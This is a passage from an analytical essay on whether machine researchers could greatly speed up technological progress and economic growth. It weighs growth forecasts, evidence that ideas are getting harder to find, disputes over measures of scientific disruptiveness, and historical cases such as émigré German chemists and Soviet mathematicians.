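| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had built cities and devised calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania came fourth. It lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. Its isolation was the longest known in human history, according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by luck.

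This is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Some had far better plants and animals to domesticate, for example. Estimates of Tasmania's population are too uncertain to show whether it was more or less densely settled than Australia. The lost bone tools are perhaps the most informative detail, since a small group can lose a skill when the few people who have it die.

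The population figures for the whole world are even less reliable. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. Other historical series offer little independent support. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that one takes its population figures from Kremer and another relies on his main source for everything before 1500.

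Kremer answers that random errors would hide a link between population and growth more often than create one. That is a fair defense against measurement error, but not against figures based on someone's guess about how populations ought to have grown. Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. One reader replied that growth also kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that a theory of separate jumps has more adjustable parameters. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous, which seems about right. The history is compatible with Kremer's feedback loop, but it doesn't show how strong the loop would be with AI in it.

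### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to researchers. They measure *AI research effort* by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling roughly tenfold a year. If companies used both gains entirely to run more copies, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent a year for the number of human researchers.

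They think AI is likely to match humanity's total research effort within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They then forecast how much research effort will grow over the following ten years. In the cautious scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows a hundred-trillion-fold.

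Next they calculate how much more research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Their equation accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump to about 21 times its present level. It must then grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the 4 percent growth that sustains the ordinary pace. Together, the jump and ten years of growth would raise research effort to about 600 times its present level. The cautious scenario raises it far more than that, and by their equation would bring over three hundred years of progress in ten.

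To illustrate the speed, they imagine the events of the last century happening at that pace, starting in 1925. Astronauts would land on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

The argument depends most on the assumption that AI's thinking can stand in for research effort as a whole. Research also needs experiments, equipment and manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by counting thinking as 70 percent of research and physical inputs as 30 percent. But they assume, rather than estimate, an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which means that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. To be safe, they then raise the required increase in thinking to 10,000-fold, which is still far below what they expect AI to provide.

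The result depends heavily on that elasticity. Suppose the world had 10,000 times as much thinking but built no new laboratories. With an elasticity of one, total research effort would rise about 630-fold, just enough to fit the century of progress into a decade. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise only 3.3-fold, and even unlimited thinking would add almost nothing more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect a better result. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, get more out of old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people and later robots to run many more experiments at once. If laboratories multiplied along with the factories, the limit on research would rise too. The pace of progress would then depend on how fast laboratories could be built, rather than on the 25-fold growth in AI researchers.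 By the same equation, laboratories that grew by 32 percent a year, like the automated factories, would still eventually support progress at about eight times the usual rate.

They also argue, less convincingly, that only the average pace across all fields matters, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine did not advance. That would be a remarkable decade, but their own list of the last century's achievements includes penicillin, nuclear power and jet aircraft, and most people promised another century of progress will expect things like these.

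They concede in a footnote that a less favorable equation would weaken their case. If extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel, even the ten-million-fold increase only just reaches the target, and "the case no longer seems clear" once ideas also become harder to find. Less carefully, they give the cautious increase in the main text as ten-billion-fold, a thousand times the figure in the paper's own table.

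### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, who were both at the research group Epoch AI, ask whether explosive growth will happen by 2100 if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak in a year, and examine three arguments for it and nine against.

Their strongest argument combines duplicating inputs with finding new ideas. Using a published estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, they calculate that growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling the workers, machines and other inputs people can build raises output by at least 60 percent. Doubling every input should raise output by 100 percent, so growth could keep accelerating even if the fixed supply of land and other inputs reduced that gain to 60 percent.

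Duplicating AI workers might be enough for rapid growth even if technology stood still. By their estimate, growth would reach 30 percent a year if people saved a fifth of their income and the computing for one AI worker cost $15,000. But that cost assumes matching a brain takes 10^15 calculations a second. Serious estimates also include ten times that number, which would raise the cost to $150,000, and people would then have to save everything they earned to reach the same growth. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years at the time of the estimate, a pace that would make up the tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots' bodies.

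They also consider a one-time burst of growth from automation, using the model in which automating 90 percent of tasks raises output a hundredfold. If output rose that much within about seventeen years, growth would average 30 percent a year or more.

As for the objections, they give each of these five a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth:

- governments restrict AI
- land, energy or capital runs short
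- automation happens too gradually
- AI is too hard to control for companies to use it widely
- official statistics fail to record the growth.

They give only a 1 to 10 percent chance to each of the other four: research becomes much harder, people insist on human-made goods and services, earlier technologies didn't speed up growth, and physics sets a limit.

Their low rating for human preferences challenges Imas's idea of a relational sector. They calculate that output would rise about eightfold even if people wanted humans to do a quarter of all tasks and found other things a poor substitute. They say this would produce explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade, though it would really have to take less than eight years. Another reply, from Shulman, is that among people with similar incomes, an hour of a human nanny's time costs about an hour's earnings, and most parents wouldn't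 pay that if an excellent robot nanny cost almost nothing. His reply is weaker where incomes are very unequal, since the rich could still easily afford human nannies.

None of the nine objections looks very strong alone, but only one has to be right to prevent explosive growth. If they were independent, and each had the probability in the middle of its range, the chance that all nine would fail would be about 24 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude instead that explosive growth is "about as likely as not", by which they mean 33 to 66 percent, and they call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low.

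Their figure is higher partly because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. They say the most likely link is how much a great many capable minds can achieve by working in parallel for a long time. If such minds can achieve a great deal, they will probably find ways around both a shortage of land and gradual automation. This reasoning about probability is sensible, but it means their estimate already includes a judgment about the value of thinking. Someone who shared Cowen's view of that value could accept all their models and still arrive at a much lower number.

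### Ways around a bottleneck

The general reply to Cowen's list of scarce inputs is that shortages are problems that intelligence can solve. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, and anyone who can supply more of it or do without it stands to make a lot of money. Cheap thinking would greatly increase the number of minds looking for ways to do either.

Fertilizer is a good example. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat when the Chilean nitrate that farmers depended on for fertilizer ran out. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had developed a way to make ammonia on an industrial scale from nitrogen in the air, so farmers no longer needed the nitrate.

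Shulman gives the example of oil and minerals, which people have often predicted would run out, but companies have learned to use lower-grade deposits. He also cites solar power. Some of the first commercial panels, in the 1950s, cost about $1,800 per watt, and by 2024 the price was around $1. That drop took seventy years, with the price halving every six or seven years on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while the number of panels in use has grown more than 100,000-fold. Manufacturers learned partly by making panels, and more thinking might not have replaced all of that practice.

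Legal barriers sometimes fail too. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, until the government gave up and repealed the bans.

Housing shortages have been much harder to fix. In New York and San Francisco, homes cost several times as much as they would cost to build, which Shulman blames on laws that in effect ban construction. High prices there hugely reward anyone who can add homes, and architects and builders already know how. But they need permission from local governments, and many of the voters own homes whose value depends on the shortage, so high prices also reward them for keeping it.

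Shulman answers that some places will allow what others forbid. A government such as Dubai's could welcome robot factories, become very rich and put pressure on other governments to follow. This is plausible for chips, robots and other goods that companies can make in one country and sell in another. Looser rules abroad would do less for someone who needs an apartment in San Francisco, or for a patient whose own government hasn't approved a drug.

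Some natural limits have held too. No amount of money has shortened pregnancy much below nine months, and more computing power has extended weather forecasts by only a few days at a time. Shulman accepts that time could be a bottleneck if some essential process has to happen in sequence, such as an eighty-year study of how human brains develop. But he says he hasn't found such a process that would stop an industrial boom, because engineers can usually run many slow processes side by side or switch to a faster one.

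The argument that intelligence gets around bottlenecks is therefore strongest when there is another way to reach the same result and nobody who profits from the shortage can forbid it. Energy and materials for factories often meet both conditions, but many of Cowen's examples, such as drug approval and university committees, fail the second.

Past successes may also make today's bottlenecks look easier to remove than they are. People haven't managed to remove the remaining ones with current intelligence and at current prices, so these are probably harder on average than the ones solved long ago. Removing the earlier bottlenecks also took more than thought. Haber had a working laboratory process for making ammonia in 1909, but the first factory didn't open for another four years, and much of that time went into testing thousands of catalysts and redesigning steel vessels that kept bursting.

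## Does more research effort bring more discoveries?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The skeptics' best statistic concerns how much harder they have become. The United States puts more than twenty times as much effort into research as it did in the 1930s, yet its productivity grows no faster. Skeptics can reasonably ask why adding a great many machines would speed up growth when adding so many researchers didn't.

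### Chips, crops and cancer

The statistic comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and colleagues. They treat growth as research effort multiplied by *research productivity*, the rate of progress divided by that effort. If a field improves by 2 percent a year with 100 researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year with 400, its research productivity has fallen by three-quarters. They measure effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. A company that spends $20 million a year on research when such workers earn $100,000 a year counts as having 200 researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment.

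Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In farming, American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but spending on developing better seeds generally rose much faster. For medicine, they compare research with the years of life saved by falling death rates. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 but just over one by 2006, although the figure had risen in the decade before 1985. The number of new drugs per researcher also fell.

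Bloom and his co-authors write that they found this pattern everywhere they looked. Cotton is a small exception, since its research productivity rose by one of their two measures. Across the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, halving roughly every 14 years.

### The equation for producing ideas

They summarize the pattern in one equation:

growth rate of technology = constant × research effort / (level of technology)^β

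The number β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, as in Kremer's simplest model, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, they make the same absolute improvement every year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists. If β is above 1, even the absolute improvements shrink. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology gives an estimate of β.

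| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Effort needed to keep the same pace after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8 percent | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| American farming | 1970–2007 | 3.7 percent | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Corn yields (lower estimate) | 1969–2009 | 6.2 percent | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1 percent | 3.1 | 8.6 times |

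Chips are the mildest case. Each doubling required only about 15 percent more researchers, but over some twenty-one doublings that compounds to roughly 18 times as many.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder" at all. Chips had become millions of times as dense, so the latest doubling added millions of times as many transistors as the first, and it seems unsurprising that this took more people. This is a good objection for chips, where β is below 1 and each researcher adds more transistors than ever, but it doesn't work for the whole economy, where β is well above 1 and each researcher's absolute contribution has also shrunk.

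The economy's β of 3.1 depends on how one measures wages. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so wages for researchers of a given ability may have risen faster than the data show. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2019) adjusts for this, which lowers β to 2.5. Using income per person instead of wages gives 2.6.

### Ten times as many researchers

Suppose β is 3 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year. After each 1 percent improvement in technology, maintaining the same growth rate requires 3 percent more effort, so technology grows by about 1.3 percent a year. Now suppose research effort suddenly increases tenfold, then continues to grow by 4 percent a year.

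At first technology advances ten times as fast. But faster progress brings researchers to harder problems sooner, so the pace falls. It returns to normal once the problems are ten times as hard as they would otherwise have been. Difficulty rises with the cube of the level of technology, so by then that level is about 2.15 times (the cube root of ten) what it would otherwise have been.

| Years after the increase | Yearly growth of technology | Technology compared with what it would have been |
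|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 percent | The same |
| 5 | 5.1 percent | 1.38 times |
| 10 | 3.4 percent | 1.58 times |
| 20 | 2.2 percent | 1.81 times |
| 50 | 1.5 percent | 2.06 times |
| In the long run | 1.3 percent | 2.15 times |

The same equation, with the same β, can support both a skeptic and an optimist. A skeptic can point out that ten times the research effort little more than doubles technology and leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, while doubling the effort raises technology by only 26 percent. An optimist can point out that the first decade after the tenfold increase brings about 44 years of ordinary progress. At 4 percent a year, research effort would have taken nearly sixty years to grow tenfold anyway, so the sudden increase permanently moves technology nearly sixty years ahead of schedule.

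The historical twentyfold increase in research effort over eighty years is roughly what it takes to keep growth steady when β is about 3. If effort had stayed flat for those eighty years in this example, technology would have improved by about 60 percent instead of almost tripling. The extra researchers therefore made a large difference, even though the growth rate didn't rise. So ideas can get harder to find without progress stopping, as *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues.

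The burst would be slower if researchers duplicated one another's work. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption about duplication, ten times the effort would at first make progress only about 5.7 times faster. The long-run gain would still be about 2.15-fold, because the historical relation between effort and technology already reflects past duplication.

For any of this to apply, a machine must also be able to do all of a researcher's work. Chad Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

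### Ideas or growth

Bloom and his co-authors use growth to infer how hard ideas are to find, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares this to a car that burns more fuel without speeding up, which could mean that the engine has reached its limit or that the brake is on.

The study that Goldschlag and Ozimek used in their argument about adoption, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), tried to separate the two by counting patents. Patents per research dollar fell among publicly traded companies between 1977 and 2017 but rose across all American firms. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, so studies of manufacturers or public companies missed a growing part of invention. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its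 research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents, and by 2016 about 4.8 percent more. Even at the later rate, doubling a firm's research budget goes with only about 40 percent more patents.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 new ideas every year. That is 10 percent growth when the world has 10,000 ideas, but 1 percent when it has 100,000. By Bloom's measure, research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths, while a patent count would show no change. But steady output per researcher corresponds to a β of only 1. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, something else must explain why the economy's β appears to be 3.

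Besides the causes Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest, Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas have become harder to sell. But Fort and her co-authors admit that unpatented ideas could matter more and could have become harder to find.

They also complain that Bloom's equation can fit any history if one chooses a new β for each field and period. The estimates above do range from 0.2 to 4.5. It seems best to treat β as a summary of a field's past progress, and to be careful about using it to predict the effects of a thousandfold increase in research effort, which no field has experienced.

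### Crowded fields

More papers may make it harder for any new idea to get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. When it published 100,000 a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent.

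In large fields, the most-cited papers also tend to keep their rank from year to year. Chu and Evans compared each year's ranking of a field's fifty most-cited papers with the next year's, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order doesn't change. They estimate a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000.

Chu and Evans offer two reasons. Overloaded readers understand a new paper by relating it to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to established work. New ideas also compete so intensely that none has time to spread. A paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 percent typically took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000, so papers in the larger field rarely build a reputation gradually. Chu and Evans can't rule out other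 causes, but field size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time.

Chu and Evans score how *disruptive* each paper is, roughly whether later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Papers in the top 5 percent of scores make up 8.8 percent of the output of a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.6 percent of the output of a field with 100,000. That is 88 papers in the small field and 600 in the large one, so the large field has a hundred times as many papers but only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. This is evidence of steeply falling returns, though it doesn't show that additional research is useless.

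### The dispute about disruptiveness

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied the same kind of score to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. For each paper, they looked at what people published over the next five years:

disruptiveness = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite the original alone, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The average score fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science examined.

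*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the apparent decline came from better record-keeping. If the database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are zero and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the original graphs. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in disruptiveness among papers almost disappeared. They also opened 100 papers that another database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have them.

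Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics' database contained many items that aren't research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. The original study's database contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and had recorded the references of 45 of those correctly. When Park and his co-authors removed every paper without references from the critics' data, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, the size of research teams rose by 28 points on the same scale.

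According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, *Nature* published the criticism and the reply on August 12, 2026. By then the critics had softened their claim. Their 2024 title called the faulty records the "hidden drivers" of the decline, while the published title says they "can partially drive" it (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). The score probably did fall, but by less than the original graphs suggested.

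The meaning of the fall is much less clear. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* explains that the score is based on the assumption that a paper has made older work irrelevant if later authors stop citing that work. Many great papers don't make older work irrelevant. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham gave physicists and chemists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in materials, and Kohn later won a Nobel Prize for the theory behind it. Its score is −0.22, because people kept citing the earlier work too. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to how researchers had used such scores to argue about mandatory retirement for older academics.

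The journalist Max Kozlov reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed about the same since 1945, although their share fell sharply. Because science grew enormously over that period, this is the closest thing here to evidence for the no-gain claim. But Kozlov also reported that the average disruptiveness score fell most steeply between 1945 and 1970. American productivity grew unusually fast in those years, so the score is a poor guide to how research affects economic growth.

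### What machine researchers would change

The most familiar explanation for falling research productivity is that scientists have used up the easy ideas. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* describes this view, in which the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Machine researchers would help by working on the harder problems in much larger numbers, but they would also use up each field's easier ideas faster, which is why the burst in the worked example fades. They could do better by opening new fields, where easy problems remain. Park and his co-authors cite studies that find *increasing* disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as AI and fetal surgery. It isn't known whether large numbers of machine researchers would start such fields or mostly crowd into existing ones.

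Machines have a clearer advantage if the trouble is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the *burden of knowledge*. As a field accumulates results, each newcomer has more to learn before contributing. Jones reported in 2009 that as knowledge grows, people make their first invention later and work in larger teams. A scientist who retires at 65 and starts original work at 35 instead of 30 loses five of 35 productive years, or 14 percent. Specialization limits that loss, but then several people have to learn what one used to know, and they have to explain things to each other. An AI company has to train a model only once before copying it, and one model can know several specialties. Copying would also help if research productivity has fallen because expanding research brought in less suitable people, an explanation that Fort and her co-authors attribute to Ekerdt and Wu.

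Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, warn that this help could sometimes slow innovation. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge so that human researchers can combine it into new ideas, but it sometimes filters out a detail that would have proved valuable later. AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but between those extremes, faster progress in AI can slow innovation. The danger should be smaller if AI does the research itself and can go back to the original papers.

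More machines could most easily make things worse where incentives are poor. Universities and funders often reward scientists for the number of papers they publish. The information scientist Vincent Larivière calculates that papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023 (Matthews, 2025, *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*). If AI makes publishable papers almost effortless to produce and the rewards stay the same, the crowding that Chu and Evans describe should get much worse. AI can also read papers, so it might find good ideas that no human has time to read. But people would still decide which projects to fund, and they would have many more to choose from. A company that uses machines to solve its own engineering problem largely avoids this difficulty, because it can test the result itself and doesn't need to impress anyone else.

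Some of the apparent slowdown may be mismeasurement, because national statistics leave out benefits such as longer lives. But mismeasurement can't explain all of it, since Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity fell even when they measured progress in transistors per chip and bushels per acre, which are easy to count. Adding machine researchers wouldn't correct the statistics, and it could make papers and patents even less useful as measures of discovery by making them easier to write.

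Fort and her co-authors also mention recent work suggesting that ideas have become harder to find because researchers have too little equipment. A large supply of machine researchers would make this shortage worse.

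## What happened when scientists were added or removed

Research effort has grown alongside schooling, trade, population and much else, so economists can't tell from century-long totals how much an extra researcher adds. They can learn more by comparing a field or department that suddenly gained or lost scientists with one that didn't, if the change had little to do with how promising the research was. Such changes have followed dictatorships, the collapse of an empire and scientists' early deaths.

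### The scientists who fled Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics from German universities, and in 1938 extended the dismissals to Austria. Allied bombers later wrecked many of the buildings where the remaining scientists worked. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) used these losses to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment, since some departments lost far more of one or the other.

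Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced it by only 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how far a typical department is from the average.) The dismissals also did lasting damage, unlike the bombs.

This is good evidence that scientists are harder for a department to replace than laboratories. It is weaker evidence about science as a whole, because a German department lost all of a physicist's later papers even if the physicist wrote them in Princeton. The dismissed scientists also weren't a random sample. They included Max Born, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum mechanics. The bombing result doesn't show that scientists can manage without laboratories, because Germany rebuilt the ones it lost.

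About 2,400 German Jewish academics had fled by 1944. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied the effect of the chemists among them on American invention. They compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields.

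Moser and colleagues also checked whether the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to boom. They used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when the chemists could hardly have been choosing specialties to suit the American market, and still found a substantial increase.

Most of the benefit came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, since established inventors there became no more productive. That makes the 31 percent hard to interpret, because the newcomers might otherwise have invented something else. If two fields produce 100 patents each, and chemists then switch fields until the counts are 110 and 90, the first field is 22 percent ahead of the second, but the country has no more patents than before. The study shows that a few experts can bring new researchers into a field, but not how much American chemistry gained in total.

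### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of posts

Soviet mathematicians worked largely cut off from the West. The authorities opened their foreign mail and required special permission to publish abroad. As a result, Soviet and Western mathematicians specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

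*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by the economists Borjas and Doran, compares American mathematicians who had worked on Soviet specialties with those who hadn't, before and after 1992. If talented newcomers make the people around them more productive, the first group should have gained more.

The newcomers were talented. Between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré published 27 papers, compared with 7 for the average American. They also knew things that Americans didn't. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled.

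Even so, the Americans who worked on Soviet specialties did worse. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose past work perfectly matched the Soviet mix of fields would have published 2.2 fewer papers over those seventeen years than one whose work didn't overlap with it. That is about a third of the average American's output, though hardly anyone's work matched perfectly. Among the quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most, the number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by nearly a fifth. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but they didn't produce more highly cited papers than before.

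The most likely reason is that universities created very few new posts. Mathematics departments that award doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, while the number at the leading departments fell. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help the émigrés settle into American mathematics, and all of them refused. Young mathematicians suffered the most. At universities that hired an émigré, they became about 10 percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, usually to a weaker department. Many others whose work overlapped with Soviet research stopped publishing.

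Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers American mathematicians would have published each year if the émigrés had never come. They used somewhat different methods for the two periods.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
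| Difference from the expected number | −236 | +284 |

They conclude that there is "no evidence" that the émigrés greatly enlarged American mathematics. The figures for the 1990s support this, since the total number of papers was slightly below what they expected. Over the longer period, however, the total was 284 papers a year above expectations, about two-thirds of what the émigrés published. The margin of error is about 330 papers in either direction, so the data are compatible with anything from the émigrés displacing no American papers to displacing them one for one.

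Counting papers may also overstate displacement. If journals print a fixed number of pages, the number of papers can't rise much even if the mathematics improves. Citations, which allow for quality, were about 4 percent above the expected number, though that difference is within the margin of error too. But Borjas and Doran point out that a displaced proof might have led to a more important one.

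A more basic problem with citing this study against the value of thinking is that American mathematics departments barely grew, with faculty increasing by 2.3 percent in four years. Mostly, some mathematicians replaced others, and many of those who left went into other work, such as finance. The study is therefore much better evidence about competition for jobs than about what happens when a field gets more researchers.

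### When a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happens to a subfield when an eminent scientist working in it dies. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It used software that compares the topics of papers to map the 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked, and compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

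After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the star's subfield than they otherwise would have, while other scientists published about 9 percent more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 percent, although that estimate is imprecise. The number of the other scientists' papers that ended up among the most-cited 1 percent rose by 38 percent, much more than their total output did.

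The newcomers didn't publish more papers overall but wrote them in the dead star's subfield instead of elsewhere, so the deaths changed the direction of research more than its amount. Azoulay and colleagues can't say whether society gained, because they can't value the work the newcomers abandoned or the work the star would have done. The results therefore don't show that science has too many great scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that fields that need very expensive equipment may behave differently from the life sciences.

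Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous person. Stars apparently didn't keep them out by controlling money, since fewer than 1 percent of stars sat on the committees that review grant applications. Outsiders also entered less readily when the star's surviving collaborators sat on those committees, though that result is less certain. Whatever kept outsiders away, the subfield had room for good ideas that its existing researchers weren't supplying.

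The collaborators' losses fit with Waldinger's earlier work on the Nazi dismissals, which Borjas and Doran summarize. Doctoral students whose eminent supervisors had to leave did worse afterwards, but colleagues who stayed in the same departments did not. Scientists therefore seem to benefit the people they work with directly much more than others in their department.

### Skilled immigrants in companies

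A company can create a job whenever it expects the job to be profitable, so talented newcomers should displace fewer people there than in a university. In *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (2022), the economists Shai Bernstein, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues find that immigrants make up 16 percent of American inventors but produce 23 percent of patents. They also compare the collaborators of inventors who died early with those of similar inventors who lived. Collaborators patented less after a death, and the drop was larger if the dead inventor was an immigrant. Including immigrants' effect on their collaborators, they attribute 36 percent of American innovation to immigrants.

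The first two figures are simple counts, but the 36 percent needs more caution. Following only the collaborators misses other people who fill the gap, as outsiders did after star scientists died. Immigrant inventors are also a select group, so the figure doesn't predict what an average additional worker would contribute.

Visa lotteries avoid part of this problem, because chance decides which companies get an extra worker. Doran, who had studied the Soviet mathematicians, examined the American skilled-worker visa lotteries for 2006 and 2007 with Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen. They found that winning a visa had no clear effect on a company's patents, and that the new workers largely took the place of others the company would have employed. But a 2024 study by Parag Mahajan and colleagues, of a much larger lottery held in 2007, found that companies that won more visas grew and were more likely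 to survive, with no net loss of jobs for US-born college graduates.

Many workers with these visas write ordinary business software, so it isn't surprising that hiring one more rarely leads to a patent. Comparing winners with losers also misses any ideas that spread from one company to another. The lotteries provide the fairest comparison of any of these studies, but the workers they cover may have little to do with discovery.

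### Room for more minds

This evidence does not fit the no-gain claim well. German departments that lost scientists published less for decades, and American chemists patented more in the fields that émigrés joined. Where extra talent had little visible effect, the reason was usually a shortage of posts, journal pages or attention rather than of useful problems. Diaconis's problem, for example, had gone twenty years without the right person to work on it.

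A skeptic such as Cowen could accept all of that. He expects people and institutions to be the bottleneck, and the Soviet mathematicians are a small example of this. Hundreds of brilliant people arrived, but universities had few jobs for them and journals had limited space. These limits were cheaper to relax than Cowen's other bottlenecks, though, because mathematicians need little besides a salary, and any of the 54 foundations that Harvard approached could have paid for some of them.

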